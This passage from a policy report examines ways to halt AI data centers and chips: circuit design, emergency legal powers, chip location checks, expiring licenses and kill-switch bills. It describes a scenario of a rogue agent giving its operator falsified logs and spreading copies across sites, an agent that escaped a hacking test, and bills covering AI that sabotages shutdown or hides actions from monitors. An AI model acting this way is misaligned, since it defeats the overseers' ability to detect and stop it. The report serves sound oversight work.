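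A reactor's backup power helps make a shutdown safe, whereas a conventional data center's backup power keeps the computers running. A data center could copy the reactor by putting its servers on separate circuits from its cooling, storage, fire detection and door locks. After a shutdown order, the generators would still supply those systems, but the servers' breakers would stay open, leaving the servers without power.

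### Where the comparison with AI fails

A sensor can measure the pressure in a vessel, and engineers know roughly what pressure will burst it, but there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI system is dangerous. Chips can draw the same power for a harmful task as for a harmless one, and unusual network traffic might come from a cyberattack or from a customer moving a large database. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for declaring an emergency, so a shutdown computer would have no limit to compare its readings with.

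An AI system can also interfere with the evidence. In the Brown University scenario, the rogue agent gives its operator falsified logs. Three monitoring programs that read those logs would all be wrong, so requiring two of them to agree would not help. Monitors would have to draw on separate evidence, such as traffic records from the internet carrier and reports from victims.

Halting a data center isn't always safe. A refinery loses production when a valve shuts, but a hospital may lose access to its patient records when a data center stops. This makes an automatic shutdown harder to justify, and waiting for a person to decide takes time.

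Closing a refinery's valve contains the hazard because the hazard is inside the vessel, but shutting down one data center may not stop an AI system, because copies may be running in other buildings.

Data centers therefore can't yet copy the refinery's sensors and fixed limit. Breakers that open when they lose their control signal, generators that can't start until someone resets them, and regular tests would work in a data center, but people would have to make the decision that the safety computer makes in a refinery.

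### False alarms and attacks on the switch

A shutdown control that works well can also stop the wrong site. If a country had 500 AI data centers with automatic shutdown systems, and each system had one false alarm every ten years, there would be 50 false alarms a year, or about one a week.

The nuclear industry's record suggests that operators can reduce false alarms. In the early 1980s, a typical American reactor had several unplanned automatic shutdowns a year. By the 2010s the average was below one, but reactor operators had decades of shutdowns to learn from.

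Some false alarms come from connecting systems that should be separate. In 2008, an engineer updated software on an office computer at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. The computer shared data with the plant's control network, and restarting it reset the readings there. The safety system responded as if the cooling water level had dropped and shut down the reactor for 48 hours.

Attackers have also targeted shutdown systems directly. In 2017, intruders put malware, later named Triton, on the safety computers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The computers detected a fault and shut the plant down, which led to the malware's discovery. The fail-safe design worked, but the intruders had reached the equipment meant to prevent an explosion.

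A switch that let a government shut down every large data center remotely would be an even more attractive target. An intruder who took control of it could cause the kind of regional outage that critical-infrastructure rules are meant to prevent. A government could also misuse it, for instance to silence a news site or pressure a company during a dispute.

One alternative to a remote switch is for officials to send an authenticated order to the site's control room, where staff would operate a local shutdown control. This would add some minutes, but an intruder would have to deceive people at each site separately. It would not work if the staff refused the order or if an AI system had cut their communications, so a government would still need a way to send someone in.

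### Australia's power to step in

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 gives the government unusually detailed powers to intervene at a protected facility. Parliament added emergency powers for cyber incidents in 2021 and extended some of them to other serious incidents in 2024. The Act covers 11 sectors, including data storage and processing.

The home affairs minister can use these powers only if three conditions are met. An incident must have affected a critical facility or be likely to affect one. There must be a material risk of serious harm to the country's social or economic stability, its defense or its national security. The minister must also be satisfied that no existing regulatory system could provide a practical and effective response. The minister can then authorize three kinds of measure.

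| Measure | What it allows | Main extra conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Information direction | The department can require a company to hand over information | The information is likely to help the government respond |
| Action direction | The department can order a company to do something or stop doing it | The company is unwilling or unable to resolve the incident, and the order is necessary, proportionate and technically feasible |
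| Intervention | The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, can act on the company's computers itself | The incident is a cyber incident, a direction would not be enough, and the prime minister and defense minister agree |

An authorization lasts up to 20 days. Before ordering an action or an intervention, the minister must consult the company unless the delay would make the measure less effective. Disobeying an action direction is punishable by up to two years in prison.

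The government had not publicly reported using an action direction or an intervention by the end of 2024, three years after the powers took effect. The threat of using them may have encouraged companies to cooperate, but there is no way to tell from the public record. When hackers broke into the port operator DP World Australia in November 2023, the company disconnected its own systems from the internet. Its container terminals in four cities, which handle about 40 percent of the country's container trade, stopped for about three days. A protected operator can choose to halt its operations quickly, though doing so can severely disrupt its customers.

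Suppose an AI agent running in a Sydney colocation building hacked into a power company. The attack could meet the Act's conditions, and the minister could probably order the landlord to cut power to the agent's servers, because a direction can also go to other businesses in the 11 sectors. But the Act might not cover a company that was training a dangerous model and had not yet harmed anyone, because there would be no incident. A halt of more than 20 days would also need a new authorization.

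Britain's bill contains a similar power. Ministers could give directions to a regulated operator if someone had compromised its network and information systems, or threatened to, in a way that put national security at risk. A direction would have to be "necessary and proportionate". It could include "removing, disabling or modifying goods or facilities", according to the debate in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026). The next clause would give directions priority over other legal duties, so an operator that obeyed an order to disable a data hall would not breach its duty to keep the service running.

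The British test depends on a threat to the operator's own systems, so an operator that rents out space could argue that its systems were working normally while a tenant's AI attacked people elsewhere. Ben Spencer, an opposition spokesman, objected that a direction could stay "entirely secret", because ministers need not lay it before Parliament if doing so would harm national security. He wanted a report to go to Parliament's intelligence committee.

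### Contact lists, drills and two-person rules

During the Texas blackout of February 2021, utilities cut power to facilities that supplied gas to power plants, partly because many of the owners had never registered them as critical. Losing that gas made the electricity shortage worse. A list for halting AI would also need to be kept complete and up to date. Britain's seven-day rule would help, but the register would be more useful if it also named the main tenants and the people who could stop their servers at night.

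The evidence for drills at AI data centers is indirect. The fires in Strasbourg and Daejeon showed that cutting power can be slow when staff are unprepared or hesitate. The refinery formula also suggests that untested equipment becomes less reliable each year. American nuclear plants must hold a joint emergency exercise with state and local authorities every two years. Sobel (2026) proposed an amendment to the British bill in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*. It would have required regular exercises and secure communication channels.

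A useful drill would record how long the servers' power took to reach zero after the order, which breakers failed to open, and whether anything restarted by itself. To limit lost work, the operator could test each hall just after its developer had saved a checkpoint. An unannounced call to the night shift would also test the contact list without interrupting any computing.

Drills can cause false alarms too. On January 13, 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction. It had allowed one person to send an alert alone, but afterward it required two.

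A two-person rule is most useful when the two people rely on separate evidence. If each would wrongly approve a shutdown 1 percent of the time, and their mistakes were independent, both would wrongly approve it only once in 10,000 cases. In Hawaii, a second employee who heard the same confusing drill message might have made the same mistake. In an AI emergency, one person could examine the technical evidence and an official could contact the victims before each decides whether to approve a shutdown.

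The rule can also delay a necessary halt. If two named people are each reachable 95 percent of the time, both are reachable about 90 percent of the time. Letting any two of five trained people approve the order would raise the chance of reaching enough people above 99.99 percent, assuming that one event didn't make several of them unreachable. A worker who sees smoke in a battery room should still be able to cut the power without waiting for approval.

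## Can the chips themselves be stopped remotely?

No government can yet stop AI chips remotely. Researchers have designed several ways to do it, but the closest thing in commercial use is software that reports where chips are.

A control inside the chip is appealing because it would work wherever the chip was installed. A chip that needed regular permission to run would stop if that permission was withheld, whether it ran on grid power, diesel or gas, even at a site officials didn't know about or in a foreign data center inspectors couldn't enter. Researchers call chip features that report on or limit the chip's use hardware-enabled mechanisms.

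### Locating a chip by signal delay

Satellite navigation works poorly for locating AI chips. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, GPS signals often can't get through a data center's walls, and people can fake them. The main alternative is to measure how quickly a chip responds to a message.

A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip proves its identity by signing the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, then sends the result back. Nothing travels faster than light, so the round-trip time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

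Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, or about 200 in optical fiber. If a chip's reply reaches a landmark server 5 milliseconds after the server sent its request, the signal took at most 2.5 milliseconds each way. The chip is therefore within 750 kilometers of the server, or within 500 if the whole route was fiber. A 5-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore would prove that the chip was not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometers away, because a signal needs at least 17 milliseconds for that round trip.

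A slow answer proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. Each extra millisecond of delay adds 150 kilometers to the maximum distance. Placing a chip within 15 kilometers would require an exchange of no more than a tenth of a millisecond, and therefore a landmark close to the data center. The method can show that a chip has not left a region, but an official in Texas could rarely use it to identify which building to go to.

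A location check could help officials find chips, but it doesn't halt them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that a large number of chips going silent would itself warn the authorities. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes requiring new chips to prove their location in order to function. A chip that failed the test would stop when its next check was due, which could be minutes or days later.

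The checks would be cheap compared with the chips. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the policy research institute IAPS, estimates that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Another IAPS estimate, quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, is $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. Existing cloud servers might run the checks for less, since a demonstration with Nvidia's H100 chips used an ordinary Google cloud service.

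### What Nvidia's software does

Nvidia announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. It uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at their authorized locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the Fleet Intelligence tool at neoclouds outside the United States. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data center chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the number of frontier AI chips worldwide at 20.2 million, including other manufacturers' chips, so the tool covers roughly half a percent of them.

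The announcement describes verifying the identity and location of chips for US government audits, but mentions no way to shut them down. The customer runs the tool, so a company could presumably hide its chips by leaving it off, although the missing reports would be suspicious.

### Licenses that run out

Under what researchers call offline licensing, a chip would shut down or slow when its license ran out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares the license to a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computing. Once the chip has used that amount, its operator needs a new license, which could arrive over a network or on a storage device.

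Sending chips an "off" signal would be simpler, but the signal might never arrive. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) explains that no signal can reliably reach chips that are in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. Its design therefore makes chips stop unless they keep receiving approval to run, much as a train brakes if the driver lets go of a handle.

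To renew a license, the chip generates a new random number. Its owner sends the number to the licensing authority, which signs it with a secret key if it approves. The chip checks the signature and adds to its allowance of operations. Each operation uses up one, and the chip stops when none are left. Each license is valid for only one random number, so the owner can't reuse an old license.

Petrie would build this check into thousands of small circuits across the chip, each controlling something the chip needs to work. Removing the control would require defeating most of the circuits without damaging the chip. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

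In this design, the allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. If staff cut power to the servers, even briefly, the chips could not resume until the authority issued new licenses, so nobody would have to guard the breakers to prevent a restart.

Without a power cut, how quickly the chips stop depends on how long each license lasts. Petrie suggests a period such as several days, so that owners have time to restore a broken connection. If licenses lasted a week and renewals were spread evenly over it, half the chips would stop within three and a half days of the authority ceasing to issue licenses, and the rest by the end of the week. That might be fast enough to end unauthorized training, but not to contain an AI agent that could copy itself.

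An allowance measured in operations can also last longer than intended. An allowance that lasts a week at full speed would last ten weeks at a tenth of that speed. An authority that wanted a firm deadline would also need a time limit, enforced by a clock in the chip that the owner couldn't change.

Some versions would slow the chip instead of stopping it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND proposal in which chips fall to 1 percent of their normal performance when the license expires. At Colossus 2, 1 percent would still equal about 14,750 H100s. The slowdown would end a frontier training run but leave plenty of capacity for inference.

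Licensing might be possible on some chips that companies already own. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) estimated that manufacturers could add it within a year through firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. The chip would have to reject unauthorized firmware, prevent a return to older versions, and store data securely. Public documents suggest that the H100 can do all three. Someone with physical access to a chip could defeat a firmware license more easily than one built into the circuits. Intel has already sold a product that unlocks processor features by license, but Nvidia's November announcement includes no plan for such licenses.

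### Limits on links between chips

Another proposal would limit how quickly chips can exchange data outside an approved group. Ansari describes a limit of 1 gigabyte per second. That would make ordinary training across many groups of chips impractical. If a model has a trillion parameters and the update to each takes two bytes, a full set of updates is 2 terabytes. Sending it over one such link would take about 33 minutes, compared with about two seconds at 900 gigabytes per second, the top speed of Nvidia's links between H100s.

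The limit would apply from the day the chip left the factory, so it would prevent some training runs but could not halt one on command. It would barely affect inference, which can run within one rack.

Developers are also learning to train models with less communication between chips. If groups of chips exchanged updates twice a day, a 33-minute transfer would slow training only slightly. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. These models are small by frontier standards, but the trend makes a fixed limit less useful each year.

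### A sealed module around the chip

The most ambitious design is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "guarantee processor" that sits between the AI chip and everything outside it. All data and instructions pass through this processor, so it can count operations, encrypt results and block computations that break its rules.

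A sealed enclosure surrounds both processors. If it detects tampering, it erases the secret keys inside and can permanently disable the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues want to make this reaction impossible to trigger remotely so that an attacker couldn't use it to destroy chips, which means it wouldn't work as an emergency switch.

Chips would be controlled remotely through firmware updates and licenses. The guarantee processor might have to install new firmware every three months or block the chip. An authority could then halt the chip by withholding the update, but this could take up to three months. The interval could be shortened, but doing so during a crisis would probably be too late because each chip would first have to install the change. A license for large computations that expires quickly would work faster.

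FlexHEG could also prevent an escaped AI agent from running a copied model on ordinary chips in another data center, which cutting the power cannot do. A developer could encrypt the model's weights so that only approved modules could decrypt them. Halting the approved sites could then stop every copy, provided that the weights had never left the protected system unencrypted.

The module could not detect what a user intended to do with a result. Petrie and colleagues give the example of searching software for security flaws, which looks the same whether the user plans to fix the flaws or exploit them. FlexHEG could enforce a limit on the size of a training run much more easily than a ban on cyberattacks.

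Building a module that could withstand tampering by a government would take several years. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that the processor and the enclosure might need to come from different manufacturers, for example if governments did not trust a single one to make both. Early versions could use existing chip security features along with locks, seals and cameras.

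### What exists and what does not

| Design | What it could stop | How quickly | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Nothing, unless a failed check locks the chip | At the next check | Nvidia's software is in use, with no announced lock |
| Firmware license | Any computing on the chip | When the license runs out | Proposal that might work on some existing chips |
| License built into the circuits | Any computing on the chip | When the license runs out, or at a power cut | Proposal that needs new chips |
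| Limits on links | Large training runs, but little inference | Always in force | Speculative |
| FlexHEG | Computing that breaks its rules | At once for a rule already installed, otherwise at the next update or license renewal | Proposal that builds on existing security features |

In 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated the technological readiness of many measures for halting AI. Three relied on hardware-enabled mechanisms: tracking chips' locations, monitoring or restricting their use, and verifying that new chips contain the required controls. All three received the lowest rating, which means they lack "even functional prototypes" and important aspects of them are still undefined. Periodic data center inspections received the highest rating.

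Location checks have since made the most progress. In April 2026, Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms and judged that software-based location checks needed engineering work but no fundamental research. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September, found that locating chips by measuring signal delays and following up with inspections would be feasible at a "non-trivial cost". It also found that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. Two months later, Nvidia made its own location-checking tool compulsory for some customers.

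Off switches have not made similar progress. Ansari classed them as plausible but without a working prototype, and cited an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. By that estimate, if chip companies began now, the controls would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking for exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to prevent companies from smuggling advanced AI chips to China. A House committee passed a revised version in March 2026. According to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the bill would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on such chips. Periodic audits at the customer's site would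 qualify, so the act might not require any change to the chips.

On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to attach the act and two other export bills to the annual defense bill. He was the last lawmaker who had to approve the plan, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century but had not yet passed this one.

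The act would do little to help halt AI computing in the United States, where most AI compute is, because it covers only chips in foreign countries. It would not create an off switch abroad either, because it does not require features that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A supporters' fact sheet, *The Chip Security Act*, describes this as a ban on such features, but the clause it quotes only says that the act does not require them.

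Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026), which summarizes his interview with MIT Technology Review. The bill would require a license to operate advanced AI chips and a check before a chip could connect. Whether this could halt a running chip would depend on how often the owner had to renew the license.

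### Would a built-in switch be safe?

Nvidia set out its case against built-in kill switches in August 2025, under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a switch in the hardware would be a permanent flaw that customers could not control and hackers would exploit. He accepted software that customers choose to install, because they can turn it off. For the same reason, such software could not be used to stop an unwilling customer.

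Petrie's designs address part of this objection. The main version of his off switch stores no secret in the chip, so a thief who opened one would find nothing that unlocked the others. The risk shifts to the licensing authority, because someone who stole its signing key could issue unlimited licenses, and someone who destroyed every copy could disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, requiring more than one party to sign, and using different keys for different batches of chips. With 20 equal batches, one stolen key would affect 5 percent of the chips.

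The security objection is weaker against location checks, which don't require a way to turn a chip off. Critics have focused more on whether the checks would work. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale because chips sit inside servers in complicated, often opaque systems. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

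Supporters reply that much of the technology already exists. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* notes that advanced chips can already prove their identity to a distant computer. Foster recalled that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", but they put nothing in writing and the company did not confirm his account. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for identifying the country a chip is in.

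### Who would trust chips that Washington could stop?

Foreign customers may not want to depend on chips that another government can switch off. In 2025, China's cyber regulator met with the company over claims that Nvidia's H20 chips had location tracking and remote shutdown (Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denied that its chips had kill switches. In July 2026, Beijing denounced the American chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

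Transformer describes a risk that tracking requirements could push customers toward Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. For now, Huawei makes too few chips to replace Nvidia, so most customers have little choice. But if the United States could shut off their chips remotely, they would have a strong reason to support other suppliers.

Ansari considers this political problem the main objection to remote disabling, ahead of any technical one. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system for controlling chips could invite serious abuse, and propose requiring several major states to approve its rules. If every government had to approve each license renewal, any one of them could stop the chips by refusing. If a majority were enough, a government that saw an emergency first would have to persuade others before it could stop them.

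### Chips already in use

Any control that requires new hardware would not cover the chips already in data centers. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* notes that manufacturers cannot add these mechanisms to existing chips without suitable firmware, so the gap would last as long as those chips remain useful. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that someone could stockpile legal chips that lack the controls and use them to train prohibited models.

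Officials would also struggle to find all the existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, which traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to known companies. About 1.1 million of the rest are counted under China, and the others belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

As total AI compute grew, chips without the new controls would make up a smaller share of it. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues cited a forecast that AI compute would increase tenfold in two years. At that rate, the chips in use when the controls arrived would provide only a tenth of the world's AI compute two years later. This would help in halting frontier training, which needs ever more computing, but would help much less in halting inference.

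A rule that covered only Nvidia would also miss chips designed by other companies. Amazon's New Carlisle campus uses the company's own Trainium chips, and Google also designs its own. The United States could regulate all three companies, but it could not make Huawei add an American license check.

### Stopping by default

A power cut works only if someone notices the danger, gives an order and carries it out. Chips with an expiring license stop unless someone approves a renewal. This would help if an AI system had deceived the operator's staff or taken over their accounts, because the operator could not keep the chips running without the licensing authority's approval.

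The advantage depends on how the authority approves renewals. It would probably automate approvals because of the number of requests, and an automated server might renew a dangerous system's license like any other. Someone would again have to notice the danger and intervene. To keep shutdown as the default, the authority would have to require evidence that the operator still had control, such as a recent inspection or a successful shutdown drill.

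Stopping chips by default also makes mistakes more harmful. If every license lasted an hour and the licensing service failed for two, every chip that depended on it would stop, including those serving hospitals and banks. A breaker that opened by mistake would affect one site. Week-long licenses would keep the chips running through the same failure, but they would also let a dangerous system run for up to a week. The authority could give short licenses to large training runs and longer ones to essential services, as long as it knew which chips did which work.

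A mass expiry could also disturb the grid, as a mass disconnection would, unless the authority staggered the expiry times.

In a shared building, licenses would be more precise than a power cut. The authority could refuse to renew the licenses for one tenant's chips while the cooling and the other tenants' servers kept running.

Koopmanschap and Barten still treat shutting down the whole facility as the reliable last resort when monitoring leaves doubt. They assume an operator can cut all the power from a single point, which OVH's staff in Strasbourg could not do. But an owner can install a central shutoff years before licensed chips become common, and it would stop the chips already in the building.

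## Who could order an AI facility shut down, and how fast?

A central shutoff helps only if the owner is willing to use it or someone else has the authority to order it. Colgan and colleagues, the Brown University researchers who ranked responses to an escaped AI system, looked for that authority in American law. In October 2026 they concluded that if officials had to stop an AI system by cutting its electricity, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law".

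### A rogue agent on rented servers

Colgan and colleagues test the law against their example of a mid-sized firm whose AI agent, running in a colocation data center, breaks into hospitals and utilities and hides this with false logs. The developer of the underlying model can't shut the agent down, because its license to the firm only governs what the firm may build and sell. Nobody can revoke all of the agent's passwords and accounts either, because the agent created many under the firm's verified billing arrangements and no complete list exists. The agent also adapts faster than the people responding to it.

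That leaves the firm, the landlord and the utility. If they don't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues see the courts as the realistic route to a shutdown and call cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop". They list five ways an order to cut the power could fail. For example, the AI agent's hardware could be hard to locate, backup power could keep it running, or legal and institutional uncertainty could get in the way.

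The legal problem is partly that the rules are old. As Heatmap News explains, the people who wrote electricity law did not imagine that software in one building could harm people thousands of miles away and require an immediate response.

### Laws that come close

Several existing laws come close to allowing a quick shutdown, although lawmakers wrote each of them for another purpose.

| Law | Who could use it | What it allows | Why it falls short |
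|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Energy Secretary | Ordering power plants to run and utilities to connect and deliver electricity | It does not mention cutting off a customer |
| Federal Power Act, section 215A | Energy Secretary, after the president declares a grid security emergency | Emergency orders without notice or a hearing, for up to 15 days at a time | The threat must be to the grid itself |
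| Communications Act, section 706 | President | Closing wire communication facilities | It requires war or the threat of war, and cuts the network rather than the power |
| Local building codes | Building official | Having a utility disconnect a building to remove an immediate hazard to life or property | The codes deal with unsafe buildings, and backup power stays on |
| Texas disaster law | Governor | Commandeering private property to cope with a disaster, including a cybersecurity event | It applies only in Texas, and its use against a data center would be new |

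The Energy Department used Section 202(c) in January 2026 to make backup generators available, but the section covers more kinds of emergency than its past use suggests. It applies to emergencies caused by power shortages "or other causes", which might include an AI system attacking the grid. However, the Secretary can only order more connection and delivery of electricity, so the section doesn't authorize an order to cut power to an AI facility.

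Section 215A fits the Brown scenario better, because the agent has broken into utilities. The Energy Secretary could order a utility to take measures that protect the grid, which might include disconnecting the attacker's servers. Officials would have to show that the intrusion threatened the grid's reliability and argue that an AI agent had committed a "malicious act", a phrase Congress presumably wrote with human attackers in mind. If the agent had broken only into hospitals, the section would not apply.

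Building codes offer the most direct way to cut a facility's power. The International Building Code, a model that most states adopt in some form, lets a local official authorize an emergency disconnection before notifying the owner if there is no time to give notice first. A judge might well reject the argument that a sound building is a hazard because of what its tenants' software is doing in another state, but the utility could have cut the power by then.

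Officials therefore have more options than Colgan and colleagues' conclusion implies, but none they could count on. A customer can sue a utility for disconnecting it unlawfully, so the utility's lawyers would probably want a clearer order than these laws support. Most of these options would also leave the generators running.

### How fast a court could act

In an urgent case, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day. The judge can do this without hearing from the other side if the evidence shows that waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period.

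Courts have stopped harmful software this way before. For years, criminals had used a program called Coreflood to control other people's computers. In April 2011, at the Justice Department's request, a federal court in Connecticut allowed the government to replace the criminals' control servers and send infected machines a command to stop running the program. Within about ten days, the number of infected American computers contacting the control servers had fallen by almost 90 percent.

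The Coreflood case rested on wire fraud and illegal interception by human criminals. In the Brown scenario, the firm doesn't know what its agent is doing, so it may not have intended any fraud. The government or a victim, such as a hospital, could try another legal theory, but the firm would have more to contest if the theory were novel.

The order also has to bind a company that can stop the servers. A restraining order applies to the parties in the case and to anyone who knows of it and is actively working with them. A landlord that only rents out space might not be bound, so the government's lawyers would have to identify the landlord and name it in the lawsuit.

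An unwilling company can cause a long delay even when the order is clear. On February 16, 2016, a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected and never complied, and the government dropped the case 41 days after the order because it had found another way into the phone. A colocation landlord would have less reason to fight, since it has no stake in the agent. It might worry about breaching its contract with the tenant, but a court order would largely remove that worry.

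The government has also stopped AI models without cutting power to a data center. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. The block was temporary, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The case shows that officials can sometimes adapt an existing law when the developer still controls its models, but in the Brown scenario the developer has given up that control.

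### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The breach began during an internal test of the models' hacking skills.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model's inference, end or suspend users' access, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, would have 90 days after the bill became law to write the detailed rules. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving users to an earlier version.

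The department could order a company to take any of these steps after a "covered incident", and would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Four kinds of event count:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
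- It enters a "loss-of-control scenario", which means that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

An incident must already have happened, but the system need not have hurt anyone. Concealment alone is enough. The last category is so broad that a customer-service agent that handed out unnecessary refunds to earn good ratings would arguably fall into it. The main safeguard is that the department's order must be proportionate.

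After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify this through an audit, remote data or an on-site inspection. The bill requires the company to comply "as soon as practicable" but sets no deadline for stopping the system. It doesn't specify when the order would end or who could approve a restart.

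The reporting deadline is also long for an emergency. A company would have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it, compared with 24 hours for a first report under Britain's cyber security bill. The department could act sooner if it heard from a victim or from its own investigators.

A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That is about 7 percent of what a one-gigawatt data center could earn in a day, by Holbrook and colleagues' estimate, but about 15 days' revenue for a company at the bill's minimum size. The department could impose the fine only after notice and a hearing. To force an unwilling company to stop at once, the department would have to ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, the same route Colgan and colleagues consider realistic today.

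### Whom the bill would miss

The bill covers AI systems developed with computing that would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. It applies only if the company also offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The department could change these definitions by rule.

In the Brown scenario, the agent's false logs would count as concealment, making this a covered incident. But the mid-sized firm running the agent probably earns too little to be covered. The developer probably earns enough, but an order to the developer would achieve nothing because it doesn't control the licensed copy. The landlord, which could open the breakers, isn't an AI company. The department could narrow this gap by making developers keep a way to shut down the copies they license, though the bill doesn't clearly require it.

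The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that covered incidents must occur outside structured testing, while this one began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. OpenAI's critics could answer that the test ended when the agent escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming (adversarial testing) as happening in a controlled environment. The fact that the model was unreleased would still be a problem, since the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. For the same reason, the bill would probably not cover a dangerous model still in training.

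At the end of November 2026, the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to reintroduce it, but he will then be chair of the House Democratic caucus, the fourth-highest position in the new majority.

### Other American proposals

Representative Thomas Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced the AI Emergency Button Act on September 24, 2026. It would require AI developers to install an emergency kill switch, according to his news release.

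A day earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had presented a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. A ban applies before anything goes wrong, so it doesn't depend on anyone recognizing an emergency in time. But the new department would still need a way to stop the computers of a company that ignored the ban.

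California's government has asked for advice on a "kill switch" for frontier AI models but does not yet require one. In State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom told a state agency to recommend possible changes to the state's AI safety laws by November 16, but the order gives no official the power to shut anything down. One possible change is the kill switch, with an independent organization regularly verifying that it works. Another would require AI companies to report more kinds of loss-of-control incidents.

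Regular verification would catch a switch that had stopped working, but California doesn't yet have the verifiers. The same order gives the agency until May 1, 2027 to publish the criteria for approving them.

Congress could also limit what California may require. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on overseeing advanced AI, would stop states from adding new requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, later released a summary of a version that would let states keep stricter laws, but she had not released matching text by late November. Under the original version, California might be able to require a shutdown switch but not an outside audit of whether it works.

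### The British amendment

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the UK Parliament, proposed *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, which would have allowed regulations that let a minister shut down a data center or an AI system running in one. Eleven other members, including two Conservatives, supported it.

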